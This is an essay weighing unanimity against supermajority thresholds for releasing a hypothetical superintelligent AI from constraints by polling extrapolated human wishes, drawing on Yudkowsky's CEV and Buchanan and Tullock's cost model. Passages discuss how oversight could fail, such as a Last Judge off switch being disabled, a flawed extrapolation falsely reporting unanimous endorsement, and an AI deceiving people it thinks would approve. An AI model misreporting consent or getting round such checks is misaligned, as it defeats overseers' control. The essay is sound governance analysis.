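# Unanimity or a Supermajority: How Much Extrapolated Agreement Should Release an AI from a Constraint?

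## What does it mean to release a constraint by polling what people would want?

Some proposals for very capable artificial intelligence (AI) would have the system act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, rather than on what they ask for today. Its designers may want to set certain limits at the start, before anyone trusts its estimates of what people would want, and a procedure for lifting them later. One natural procedure is a kind of poll in which the AI estimates, for each person, whether a better-informed version of that person would favour lifting a limit, and the limit is lifted once enough of them would. Whether "enough" should mean everyone or only a large majority is an old question about constitutions, which the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treated in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) as a comparison of costs. Writers on AI have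 said little about the question in this form, and the best-known proposal for acting on idealised wishes specifies no percentage.

### Fred and the two boxes

That proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes a man named Fred who faces two boxes, A and B, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred said without helping him. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was.

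The helper extrapolates Fred's volition by imagining a Fred with better information and asking what he would choose. The answer is Fred's extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article on the same idea, gives an everyday example. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring lemonade because you think your friend would ask for it if they could see inside. In the article, extrapolation can also mean imagining that a person had considered more arguments or knew themselves better, perhaps with more self-control. The article marks verbs with an asterisk (what people would want*, how they would vote*) to distinguish the idealised wish from the actual one.

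The diamond is an easy case because the Fred who knows the answer hardly differs from the Fred who asks. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and asks what he would want the code of a safe AI to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer. Different educations would probably lead him to write different code, and today's Fred might not recognise any of the men he could become. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for the difficulty of explaining an extrapolated wish to the present person. He uses "spread" for uncertainty or randomness in what the extrapolated person would want, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow and nobody can compute whether he will. Some questions about the hunter-gatherer are still easy to answer. He does not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want an AI to cover the solar system with paperclips.

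### From one person to humankind

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extrapolates what everyone alive would want and has the AI act where the results agree. Yudkowsky describes it as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and had done more of our growing up together. Arbital gives the example that nearly all extrapolated people might want not to be turned into paperclips, but they might never agree on the best pizza topping. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and take no action on pizza toppings. On the separate question of how much agreement is needed, Yudkowsky counted how strongly people wish for something as well as how many do.

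Yudkowsky proposed CEV as an initial dynamic, meaning the first procedure that the AI runs, rather than as a permanent government. One of its first tasks is to find out which procedure people would prefer instead. The answer might be an improved method of extrapolation, a legislature, or a constitution. If people would rather not have their extrapolated wishes acted on at all, the system should replace itself with something else they want or shut down in an orderly way. This appeals to designers because the first version doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough to find out what people would prefer.

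Nobody has built an AI that polls what people would want in this way, and Arbital advises against trying it with the first advanced AI. There are also doubts in principle. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a single coherent endpoint, and *Societal and technological progress* (2025) calls the idealised volition unknowable in practice. The question of thresholds is worth asking only if we assume that an AI could estimate what people would want reasonably well.

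### Why start with constraints at all?

Yudkowsky wanted no list of protected rights in the initial dynamic. He thought he would get at least three wrong if he wrote down ten. He guessed that the successor procedure would contain a bill of rights that humankind, not the programmers, had chosen. A designer who begins with constraints therefore departs from the 2004 proposal and needs a reason for doing so.

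One reason is that the first extrapolation may be faulty and some acts cannot be undone. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Can't Unbirth a Child* supplies material for this argument. He imagined that somebody creates a sentient AI, one capable of having experiences, and that it goes on to create trillions of others. They are peaceful and pay their way, but they also care very strongly about making giant cheesecakes, and one day they sue for legal rights and try to register to vote. Humans would then be a tiny minority among people with equally good claims, and would have no decent option. He advised against creating any new intelligent species until we, or some other decision process, understand the implications. We can always give a system sentience later, but we cannot undo that step.

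Yudkowsky's advice was for human designers, and he left open what a nonsentient superintelligence might safely decide. Still, the advice already has the form of a constraint with a release condition, because it holds until somebody understands enough. Yudkowsky does not settle who should judge whether anyone does.

Present-day documents have a similar gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. It attaches no number to either condition. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, contains a short list of hard constraints that no user or business customer can unlock. Anthropic accepts that treating these constraints as uncrossable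 may sometimes be a mistake, expects that parts of its current thinking may come to look "deeply wrong in retrospect", and intends to revise the document. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the text does not settle who has to approve a change.

A different answer is that some limits should have no release procedure. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even extrapolated volition may not override. An AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity would endorse some benevolent deception. The floor would forbid this at any level of extrapolated agreement, even unanimity. A releasable constraint is weaker, and suits designers who think a limit is wise now but do not trust themselves to impose it for ever.

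### A vote that nobody casts

The electorate for a release is the set of beings whose extrapolated endorsement counts. The word "electorate" is slightly misleading, because its members do not cast votes. An extrapolated endorsement is the AI's estimate that a person's extrapolated volition favours a given release, and the person may never hear of the question. Arbital's electorate would include very young children and tribes that have had no contact with the outside world. In an ordinary poll, by contrast, people answer the question themselves. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement of principles with several hundred signatories, comes with a poll of 1,004 likely American voters, in which 80 per cent chose keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, 10 per cent chose fast and lightly regulated AI, and 10 per cent were not sure.

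An AI's estimate of what people would want has a margin of error. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that is 99 per cent confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 per cent of the population agreeing on some proposition. Elections also have errors, but those come from counting votes that people cast, whereas the AI has to infer what the votes would be.

The estimate can also contradict what the living person says. Yudkowsky would not allow this among humans. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky thought different precautions apply to a superintelligence, and he conceded that its conclusions might not match the best vote that any real adult humankind would cast. He expected direct voting to replace the estimate once people's decisions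 had come close enough to their volitions.

There may also be no definite answer to find. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, stress that the context of a decision shapes people's preferences, and that observers seldom capture those preferences objectively. They are writing about surveys and computational tools for finding common ground among actual people. The point seems to apply more strongly to imagined people, because whoever specifies the extrapolation also chooses which facts the imagined person learns and how long she thinks about them.

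### Threshold and default

The threshold is the share of the electorate that must endorse a release. Under unanimity it is 100 per cent. Under a supermajority rule it is between 50 and 100 per cent. Human constitutions commonly use two thirds or three quarters, but a designer could choose 90 or 95 per cent.

The outcome depends on both the threshold and the default, which is what happens when too few people agree. Suppose 60 people out of 100 would lift a constraint and 40 would keep it. If lifting the constraint requires 90 per cent support, it stays. If keeping it requires 90 per cent support, it lapses, as a law with an expiry date does unless a legislature renews it.

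When the constraint is the default, only an endorsement of release helps to remove it. An objection leaves it in place, and so does an abstention, where the person is torn or the AI cannot work out their volition. A rule can soften this by measuring the share of endorsements among people with a definite answer, just as a club may require two thirds of the members voting rather than two thirds of all members. An abstention is then better for the case for release than an objection, but still worse than an endorsement.

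### A hundred extrapolated people

One possible constraint is "the AI may not create new sentient minds". *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* contains a similar rule, that nobody should design AI systems in a way that makes them deserve personhood. To obey the constraint, an AI would have to avoid creating minds by accident as well as on purpose, for instance inside its own simulations. LessWrong's *Nonperson predicate* describes a test for this, which returns either "Don't know" or "Definitely not a person" for any computation and must never return the second answer for a person.

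Suppose the AI extrapolates whether each of 100 people would release it from this constraint, and finds that 93 would, 4 would object, and 3 have no determinate answer because the spread in what each of them would want is too great.

| Rule | The 3 count as refusals (93 of 100, or 93 per cent) | The 3 are left out (93 of 97, or 95.9 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | constraint stays | constraint stays |
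| 95 per cent | constraint stays | constraint goes |
| 90 per cent | constraint goes | constraint goes |

Unanimity keeps the constraint and the 90 per cent rule releases it, whether or not the count includes the three people who have expressed no view. A 95 per cent threshold releases it only if those three are excluded, and how to treat them is a hard question. Even with them excluded, if the AI has misread just one of the 93 and that person would really object, the share falls to 92 of 97, or 94.8 per cent, and the constraint stays.

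This constraint can interfere with the poll itself. Yudkowsky observed that an AI forbidden to model people in so much detail that the models become people may predict individuals less accurately, and that the ban might even block extrapolation on questions such as what counts as a sentient simulation. He was not discussing release rules, but his point would imply that some of the three may lack a determinate answer only because the constraint is in force. The AI could perhaps resolve their cases by running the detailed models it is asking permission to run.

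The choice of threshold is a tradeoff between protecting the 4 objectors and being able to correct the designers. If those four would consider new minds a disaster, requiring unanimity ensures that nobody creates them without their agreement, which is worth a good deal when the act can't be reversed. But the designers wrote the constraint early on, knowing less than any of the people the AI now consults, and each rise in the threshold makes their first guess harder to correct. Arbital discusses what would have happened if the ancient Greeks had given a superintelligence its goals, and suggests that they would have had it pursue glorious deaths in battle. If they had written that in as a constraint and required unanimity to lift it, one extrapolated person in all of humankind who admired such deaths would be enough to keep it.

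## How much agreement did the original proposal ask for?

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper gives two answers. Under the earlier one, the AI needs strong agreement before it does anything positive, and a determined minority can stop it. He writes that two days later he decided this requirement could trap humankind inside the programmers' first draft, and he left both the rule and his second thoughts in the published text. He was not writing about constraints with a release procedure, so any conclusion about release is an inference from his rules.

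### Easier to stop than to start

Yudkowsky called the agreement he wanted "coherence". It requires strong agreement among many extrapolated people, with no strong disagreement against it. Their wishes must also have little spread and little "muddle", his term for self-contradiction. For example, someone who would turn down a banana but complain if nobody offered one has a muddled volition about bananas.

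Coherence rises when more people actively agree, and when their wishes are backed by stronger feeling or a more settled philosophy. It falls when more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition reduces it less. Yudkowsky said explicitly that this is more than a majority vote. In his example, a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity might cancel out a slight, muddled preference among 60 per cent.

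He gave no formula, but the example implies that each person in the 10 per cent carries at least six times the weight of someone in the 60. Take the hundred people considered earlier, of whom 93 would lift the ban on creating new minds, 4 would object and 3 have no determinate wish. If each of the 4 counts six times, they offset 24 endorsements and leave 69. To offset all 93, each would need a little over 23 times the weight of an endorser, which is conceivable if the 4 regard new minds as a catastrophe and the rest are mildly curious. A threshold set as a share of people can't account for how strongly they care, so unanimity would let the 4 block the change even if they barely minded, and a 90 per cent rule would override them even if they cared more than everyone else combined.

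Silence does not raise coherence, because only active agreement does. Yudkowsky (2004) had jokingly treated silence as agreement when he announced the paper in *Update to Friendly AI theory*, writing that if he heard no objections before the singularity (the expected arrival of superhuman AI), he would assume that the entire species was happy with his plan.

He also wanted the first procedure to "be conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no,'" with coherence easier to counter than to create. The AI needs relatively little consensus to rule out a narrow set of futures, such as one particular disaster, because almost every other future stays open. It needs much more to steer humankind into a narrow set of futures. He gave the example of an 80 per cent chance that our very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. That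 may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, saw a likeness between Yudkowsky's proposal and his own, which weights human unhappiness more heavily than happiness. But he doubted that the extrapolation would settle on anything, because a prediction covers a range of possible futures and there may be no collective wish that holds across all of them. Yudkowsky had allowed for this. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, his AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or suspends itself, or shuts down.

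A release is hard to classify as a "yes" or a "no" under these rules. Lifting the ban on new minds doesn't by itself steer humankind toward any particular future, and it widens the range of possible futures. But if the AI goes on to fill a galaxy with new minds, it has steered humankind into a very particular future. A designer could separate the two steps, asking for moderate agreement to lift the ban and much stronger agreement for each large use of the new freedom. If one poll covers both steps, Yudkowsky's caution about "yes" applies fully to that poll.

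### Two days later

Yudkowsky begins the correction by distinguishing two jobs for CEV that he realised he had confused. CEV might serve as what he called a Nice Place to Live, a system that looks after the world for some time, or only as an initial dynamic that asks people which system they want. His rules about coherence suit a Nice Place to Live. He now thought they could do harm in an initial dynamic, because they are complicated, they are guesses, and people may find it hard to remove them once they are part of the structure.

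He particularly feared inertia. If the first procedure always balances the people who agree against the people who don't, humankind may never gather enough agreement to improve greatly on what the programmers wrote. He wanted "a sufficiently strong win" to be able to rewrite that procedure entirely. The old rules could stay only if, among other things, they did not "require unrealistic unanimity to leap to better meta-rules", meaning better rules about how to make rules.

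Yudkowsky used compromise as an example of a meta-rule that protects itself. Suppose a procedure settles every dispute by splitting the difference, and 90 people out of 100 want to replace it with something better while 10 want to keep it. The procedure also applies to this dispute, so half of the procedure survives. The 90 can try again, but each time they have to bargain under the rule they are trying to remove. He concluded that he would like to live in a world that required compromise over rules but not over meta-rules.

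Unanimity has the same property to a greater degree, since one person who likes the rule can preserve it. Yudkowsky did not say how strong a "sufficiently strong win" must be. Elsewhere in the paper he wrote loosely of a "majority vote" of extrapolated volitions, for instance when discussing whether a successor might give wiser people more weight. He also warned that he was still working these questions out and might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

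Arbital's article, which Yudkowsky and other editors last updated in August 2023, keeps the idea that strength of feeling counts. In its example, most people would gain very little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small group that strongly opposes it should decide the matter.

The 2004 paper supports two different answers about how much agreement should be needed to lift the ban on new minds. Lifting it would allow something large and irreversible, so the coherence rules would require far more than a bare majority and would let strong objectors stand in the way. But lifting it would also correct the programmers' first guess, and keeping the ban because a handful of people object would be the inertia that Yudkowsky came to fear.

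His distinction between rules and meta-rules partly resolves this. A ban on new minds is a rule about what may happen in the world, so it could keep a high threshold. The procedure for lifting bans is a meta-rule, and people should be able to improve it without near-unanimity. But then a majority that couldn't reach 95 per cent could try to lower the threshold first. Some constraints are also both rules and meta-rules, such as one that forbids the AI to alter its own method of extrapolation.

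Yudkowsky's view of the AI supports reading a release as a repair. In a message to the SL4 mailing list, he wrote that if all goes well, the collective volition is the same function that makes the decisions about the AI's internal code. He denied that it is something external that an independent AI tries to satisfy. On this account, a constraint in the code is an early decision made on humankind's behalf, which humankind can presumably revise.

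### A one-way hatch

The AI could avoid outvoting anyone by extrapolating each person separately and giving each their own wish. Yudkowsky thought this might make a good final arrangement but could not be the first one. A collective procedure can change into an individual one, but not the reverse, because no person's separate volition has the authority to redraw the boundaries between people. If the AI started with individuals, any mistake the programmers made about those boundaries would be permanent. Yudkowsky called this a one-way hatch and said he would have recommended starting with individuals if it had opened the other way.

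Yudkowsky's hardest case was infants. A six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to become an adult human, since that expectation lies with its parents and in its genes. If the AI extrapolated the infant alone, it might lead the child to an outcome that nearly everyone else would consider a disaster, and no one else's concern would count. He asked critics who feared the tyranny of the majority whether they were sure they did not want "a tyranny of the 95% majority" here. He accepted that he might be wrong, and told one correspondent that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a first procedure that permits coercion at all.

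Yudkowsky's argument shows that a collective procedure can hand power back to individuals, but not that it will. A majority that enjoys deciding for everybody has a reason to keep doing so. He relied on extrapolation to make people better than that, but conceded that it might fail so badly that a large majority would vote to disenfranchise the rest.

The same reasoning about one-way hatches also applies to the constraint, where it favours caution because creating new minds can't be undone. A designer who wants to avoid irreversible steps should set one threshold that makes the procedure easy to revise and a different one that makes the irreversible act hard to authorise.

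### Why he would not write down any rights

Yudkowsky kept a Bill of Rights out of the initial dynamic partly because he feared getting some of the rights wrong. He also argued that an AI can learn what an inalienable right is only by asking people, because their sense that certain acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks is recorded nowhere else. If most extrapolated people turn out not to share a programmer's perception of some right, writing it in anyway gives a small group power over everyone else. He asked his correspondent whether he would want to be governed by a minority's idea of an inalienable right if he did not share it. The correspondent replied that it would govern only the minority's own lives, and Yudkowsky answered that this was the individual procedure again.

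He also objected to short lists of principles because they leave things out. If what a person cares about is written as a sum of many components, U₁ + U₂ + U₃ and so on, perhaps up to U₂₄₅, then ten commandments might give the AI rough copies of the first ten. It would then ignore U₁₁ onwards, and might sacrifice people's liberty to keep them safe. This is a good argument against using a list as the AI's whole purpose. It is weaker against a list of prohibitions, because the AI's purpose then comes from elsewhere, though a prohibition can still block something valuable that its writer forgot.

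The Bill of Rights that Yudkowsky expected from the successor might be stricter than anything considered so far. He guessed that humankind might impose it on every later system forever, "even if we change our minds later", so no level of agreement would lift it. He could therefore accept permanent limits, but he objected to programmers setting them. He also expected later generations to say that the rights should never have been open to a vote.

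### The Last Judge

If the programmers may not build in rights, they need some other protection against a procedure that works as designed but produces something terrible. Yudkowsky suggested a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the predicted outcome and returns a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. The judge can't amend the outcome. As he put it, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not". Repeated use of an off switch still gives its holder some control over the direction, because a team that rejects one design and tries another is choosing between them. He would allow about three attempts, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3).

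Unlike an extrapolated person's objection, the judge's veto belongs to one living person and applies to the whole plan. The AI may not irrevocably start without the judge's "yes". Yudkowsky was unsure whether a judge would be necessary, and left that question to a future theory of how to verify such a system. A designer could adapt the idea to releasing an AI from a single constraint by requiring both a threshold of extrapolated endorsement and one person's consent, but Yudkowsky did not propose this.

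A good future may look appalling to the people who inspect it. Yudkowsky imagined American abolitionists of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. They would be glad that slavery had gone, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might begin to doubt abolition itself if it led to this. "Should the past have a veto over the future?" he asked. The ancient Greeks in Arbital's example face the same problem. If they inspect the outcome, they may reject it for its lack of glorious deaths. If they virtuously refuse to look, a fault in their design may turn the world into paperclips. The article suggests letting no information out of the room when the answer is 0, a refusal, perhaps by setting off explosives, so that programmers cannot use the refusal to adjust the result. It also sketches a separate check by the project's contributors.

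*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, examines a variant in which the judge is also an extrapolated person. The switch for stopping the launch may fail. Reckless people may remove it, or sensible people may disable it because it keeps stopping the launch, they suspect a fault, and a dangerous rival is close behind. The post also describes a man named Steve whose extrapolation goes subtly wrong. The resulting mind knows it did not come from a human, feels uneasy about blocking anything humans have begun, and approves a plan it dislikes. Steve does not object, because he doesn't understand the problem. If the AI applied the same faulty method to everyone in a release poll, it could report 100 per cent endorsement, and requiring unanimity would offer no protection.

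### A floor that no vote can lift

*Position*, which Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan published in June 2026, excludes some limits from the poll. It uses the structure of constrained optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best option among those that meet certain conditions. The AI should maximise competence, or success at solving the user's real problem, while meeting the conditions of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The acts that meet all three conditions form a feasible region, F. The AI looks for the most competent act inside F and declines the request if F is empty. It rules out any act outside F, whatever good that act would do. People's wishes can affect the choice within F but can't enlarge F, however many people share them.

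Yudkowsky warned against this kind of list, and his best reply is to ask, as he did of earlier proposals, what happens if the people who wrote it were wrong. Other recent work adds to this objection. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) starts from the idea that coercion needs a justification. It argues that, because of moral uncertainty, we have no sure theoretical justification for any particular constraint, though there may be a practical one. An AI that refuses a request doesn't coerce someone who can easily go to another AI. But in the case Yudkowsky had in mind, a single superintelligence might leave people with no alternative, so the need for justification would be much greater. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise asks researchers to report who defines a safety boundary and whether it suppresses some populations more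 than others. It adds that the boundary may need participatory or institutional justification in high-stakes settings.

Kazeev and Phan grant that their floor comes from a particular tradition. In *Position*, they argue that each item can still be tested independently of anybody's preferences. They say we can check a statement's accuracy against reality and its honesty against the AI's own internal probabilities. They add that majorities have often endorsed exclusionary norms. That point is stronger against ordinary votes than against extrapolated ones, because extrapolation is supposed to remove the ignorance and prejudice behind such norms. Their better argument is that extrapolation already depends on part of the floor. An AI can't work out what people would want if they knew more unless it is accurate about the facts.

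A further argument, which they do not make, applies to honesty. People learn the result of a release poll from the AI that conducts it. If enough endorsement could release the AI from honesty, nobody could afterwards trust its report of any endorsement, including the one that released it. So even a follower of Yudkowsky has a reason not to let any poll result release the AI from honesty about the poll.

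*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points to another such limit. It holds that a solution must be legitimate to be admissible, and that even a technically correct decision lacks legitimacy without due process. If that is right, no level of extrapolated endorsement is enough by itself to release an AI from a constraint, and living people must have some recognised way to challenge a release.

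The floor is also less fixed than "non-negotiable" suggests. *Position* calls for public versions of it, with reasons, that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge. It treats how strictly the floor is enforced as a practical compromise, and says enforcement should tighten over time. Living people can therefore revise the floor, though *Position* does not say how many of them must agree. Yudkowsky wrote that he would decline to help with some things even if people coherently wanted them, and that he thought it proper for a CEV to decline too. He offered this as his own opinion and left it out of the design.

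Most constraints that a cautious designer might want would not qualify for the floor. No measurement can establish whether it is right to create new minds, so a ban on creating them lacks the outside test that Kazeev and Phan rely on. They leave such contested values to pluralism. A designer who fully accepted their floor would still have to decide how many of the hundred people must agree before the ban is lifted.

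## How does the calculus of consent choose between unanimity and a supermajority?

In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) argued that a stricter voting rule better protects a person from decisions she would oppose, but requires her to spend more time and effort getting enough people to agree. They concluded that someone weighing the two would usually choose a rule short of unanimity, and would want different rules for different kinds of decision. Their examples are roads, taxes and zoning, but releasing an AI from a constraint is also a collective decision that some people may regret, so the method carries over, at least as a starting point.

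### Choosing before you know your side

The person in the model chooses a rule for a long series of decisions without knowing which side she will take in any of them. She expects to win some and lose others. Buchanan and Tullock set out the model in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, where they compare her to someone discussing the rules of a game before play starts. That player doesn't know which rules would help her in a particular round, so she wants rules that suit the average player.

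She might still try for a rule that favours her own interests, but she would have to foresee future issues and how the best general rule would settle them. She would also have to be confident that her gains on some issues would outweigh her losses on the rest. Even then, everyone else would have to accept the biased rule, because Buchanan and Tullock assume that the rule itself is chosen unanimously. They knew this raises the question of who chose the unanimity requirement, but they set it aside.

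The model is much less useful when people can predict which side of a vote they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock concede that it has little relevance to a society split into fixed groups, one of which is already dominant. Choosing a threshold for a single constraint raises a similar difficulty. Someone with firm views about artificial minds can guess how she would vote on a ban on creating them, so she will want the threshold that gets her preferred result. If she is choosing one threshold for dozens of constraints, many of which nobody has thought of yet, she is much closer to the person in the model.

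### The two costs

External cost is the loss a person expects from decisions that others take without her consent. Buchanan and Tullock write it as Cᵢ = f(Nₐ), where Cᵢ is the present value of person i's expected losses and Nₐ is the number of people, out of a group of N, who must agree before the group acts.

Suppose any resident of a town could order road repairs and charge them to everybody's property tax. Each resident would order repairs to her own street, because she would get most of the benefit and pay only a small part of the bill, and the town would spend far too much on roads. The more residents who had to agree on each order, the fewer orders would go through against other residents' wishes. If everyone had to agree, nobody could impose a bill on anybody else, so the external cost would be zero. Under any weaker rule it would be above zero, because even if 99 of 100 residents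 had to agree, any resident could still be the one left out.

Decision cost is the time, effort and bargaining spent reaching the required agreement. It rises as more people have to agree, and *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, explains why the rise is so steep near unanimity. When two people trade coconuts for apples, both can gain on a range of terms, so each hides how much she wants the deal in order to get better terms. The haggling takes time and adds nothing to what they have to share. In a group of 100 where any 51 can decide, if one member asks for too much, the others can turn to somebody else. When all 100 must agree, each member has a monopoly over her own consent, which the rest need, and she can try to take the whole gain for herself. Buchanan and Tullock thought that in a large group the cost might approach infinity, if one includes the value of bargains that never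 happen.

The difficulty of reaching agreement therefore depends on whether people who refuse can be replaced, as well as on how many must consent. It is harder to get 51 particular people to agree than any 51 out of 100. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where 20 per cent of nearby property owners can block a change to a plot's permitted use, so a developer needs the consent of the other 80 per cent. A stubborn neighbour will usually accept some compensation, because if she refuses she may not find enough allies to block the change. If the developer needed every neighbour's consent, the most stubborn one could demand nearly all the profit. Whether anyone could do the same to an AI that computes consent is a separate question.

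Decision costs also depend on the group's size and diversity. A simple majority is 51 people in a group of 100 and 501 in a group of 1,000, and it takes more work to assemble 501. The harm that a bad decision might do to any one member is about the same in both, so Buchanan and Tullock expect the smaller group to choose the stricter rule. They find that diversity makes a strict rule both more desirable and harder to satisfy. Members of a deeply divided group fear each other's decisions and want something close to unanimity, but reaching it takes far more work than it would among people who resemble one another. An electorate of all humankind would be about as large and as divided as a group of people can be.

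### An illustration with numbers

The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs. Buchanan and Tullock drew the curves without numbers, so these formulas are only illustrative. If x is the share of the group that must agree, let the external cost be 100(1 − x)² and the decision cost be 2/(1.02 − x), in arbitrary units. The external cost falls to zero at unanimity, where x is 1. The decision cost rises slowly at first and then very steeply, and the 1.02 keeps it finite at unanimity.

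| Share that must agree | External cost | Decision cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 25.0 | 3.8 | 28.8 |
| Two thirds | 11.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 |
| 80 per cent | 4.0 | 9.1 | 13.1 |
| 90 per cent | 1.0 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| 95 per cent | 0.25 | 28.6 | 28.8 |
| Unanimity | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The total is lowest at just under 80 per cent, where a slightly stricter rule would add as much to the decision cost as it would take off the external cost. This condition is 200(1 − x) = 2/(1.02 − x)², which gives x ≈ 0.798. The total changes little between 75 and 85 per cent, so a designer doesn't need to find the exact minimum. But the total at 95 per cent is about as high as at a bare majority, and at unanimity it is more than seven times the minimum.

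Simple majority has no special place on these curves. Buchanan and Tullock remarked that 51 per cent of voters does not seem much better than 49 per cent, and that anyone who thinks one half is special should show that one of the costs changes abruptly there.

### Roads and rights

A person choosing rules in this way would want different thresholds for different kinds of decisions. For ordinary public business such as fire safety or mosquito control, a bad decision does limited harm, so the model gives a moderate threshold. When a decision changes or takes away people's rights, a person who loses the vote may lose a great deal. Buchanan and Tullock therefore draw the external cost of these decisions as a curve that stays high until nearly everyone must agree. They expect people to accept high decision costs in return for something close to a veto.

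Multiplying the external cost in the illustration by ten, to 1,000(1 − x)², raises the best threshold from about 80 to about 91 per cent. Reducing the decision cost to a tenth has the same effect, because the best threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If the decision cost were zero, the best threshold would be 100 per cent. A ban on creating new minds looks more like a right than a road repair, because a mistaken release could do enormous harm. On this model, it deserves a higher threshold than a limit on the AI's electricity use.

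The model also shows when people would rather have no collective procedure. Buchanan and Tullock compare the total cost at each threshold with the cost of leaving the matter to private choice. For a constraint, the alternative to a release procedure is a permanent limit. If a permanent limit would cost a person 20 units in the illustration, she would prefer any threshold between about 61 and 92 per cent. Below 61 per cent she has too much to fear from other people's decisions, and above 92 per cent agreement is too hard to reach. If the limit would cost her only 10, she would prefer it to any threshold, because even the best threshold has a total cost of 13.1.

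### Why unanimity stays the ideal

Buchanan and Tullock called unanimity the ideal rule even though they expected people to reject it for most purposes. Their different contributions may explain why the book contains both views. In the preface, they credit Buchanan with the emphasis on unanimity, and Tullock with the central model and the insistence on quantifying decision costs in some way.

*The Rule of Unanimity*, the chapter that Buchanan shaped, starts from the Pareto criterion, which counts a change as an improvement only if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Economists can apply this test without comparing one person's gain with another's loss, but they need to know whether anyone is worse off. The chapter takes each person's agreement to a change as the evidence that it doesn't make them worse off.

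A proposal can win unanimous agreement without benefiting everyone directly, because the winners can pay the losers. When smoke from a factory dirties nearby houses, the householders could agree to tax themselves and pay the factory's owners to install a filter. If the smoke does more damage than the filter costs, there is some payment that everybody would accept. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that if no such payment exists even when bargaining is free, the supposed external cost is "only apparent and not real".

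Real bargaining takes a lot of effort, so people settle for less than unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock deny that a lower threshold produces better decisions, and they describe majority rule as one practical expedient among many. Everybody can consistently agree to such an expedient, since a person who expects to win and lose at different times may accept some losses in order to get anything done.

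The idea has older versions. Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, recalls that Rousseau looked for a form of society in which each person would "obey only himself". Rousseau based it on a unanimous contract, but held that a citizen also consents to the laws that pass against his will. Rae, a political scientist at Yale, admits that he has never understood in what sense this is consent. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that public spending should need almost unanimous approval. Buchanan and Tullock credit him with seeing that a strict rule can sometimes help a measure pass. A programme that could not win a majority under ordinary taxation might pass quickly under near-unanimity, and they thought that people would hand more decisions to the state if a strict rule protected them.

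Brennan (2012), in *Politics-as-exchange and The Calculus of Consent*, questions simply adding the two costs together, because people take on decision costs voluntarily, whereas others impose external costs on them. If coercion is bad in itself, a unit of external cost should count for more than a unit of decision cost, which moves the best threshold towards unanimity. He adds that in a community where everyone robs and is robbed, we should not measure the amount of theft by subtracting what people steal from what they lose. In the illustration, doubling the weight of external cost raises the best threshold from about 80 to about 84 per cent. Defending unanimity on these grounds would require a far larger weight.

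### Doing nothing also has a price

People can suffer when others block a decision as well as when others make one. Brian Barry criticised Buchanan and Tullock in *Political Argument* (1965), and Rae, who cites him, built a longer case ten years later. Rae quotes the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who wrote that government inaction is as much a policy choice as action. If one refusal can keep things as they are, the rule protects people who are content with the present arrangement but not those whom the arrangement harms. In Rae's example, a unanimity rule lets him keep his twenty-seventh fur coat even though its price could have fed someone else's sick child.

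The same objection applies to a constraint on an AI. Retention cost is the loss from keeping a constraint that people ought to have lifted. If 99 people want a release and one refuses, the 99 lose whatever the release would have brought them, without having consented to the loss. To them, this looks much like an external cost, but a model that sets external cost at zero under unanimity leaves it out.

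Buchanan and Tullock count the cost of inaction when they ask whether a matter should be open to collective decision at all, and again when they include lost bargains among the costs of deciding. The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017) gives this cost more prominence in its summary of the tradeoff, where it lists a lower risk that opponents will block decisions one favours as one advantage of an easier rule. But in the original model, inaction does harm only because bargaining is costly. If bargaining were free, the people who wanted a change would pay off everyone who didn't, and no worthwhile change would fail. However, some objectors, such as a person who thinks it wrong to create new minds, may refuse any payment, and then the retention cost remains even if bargaining is free.

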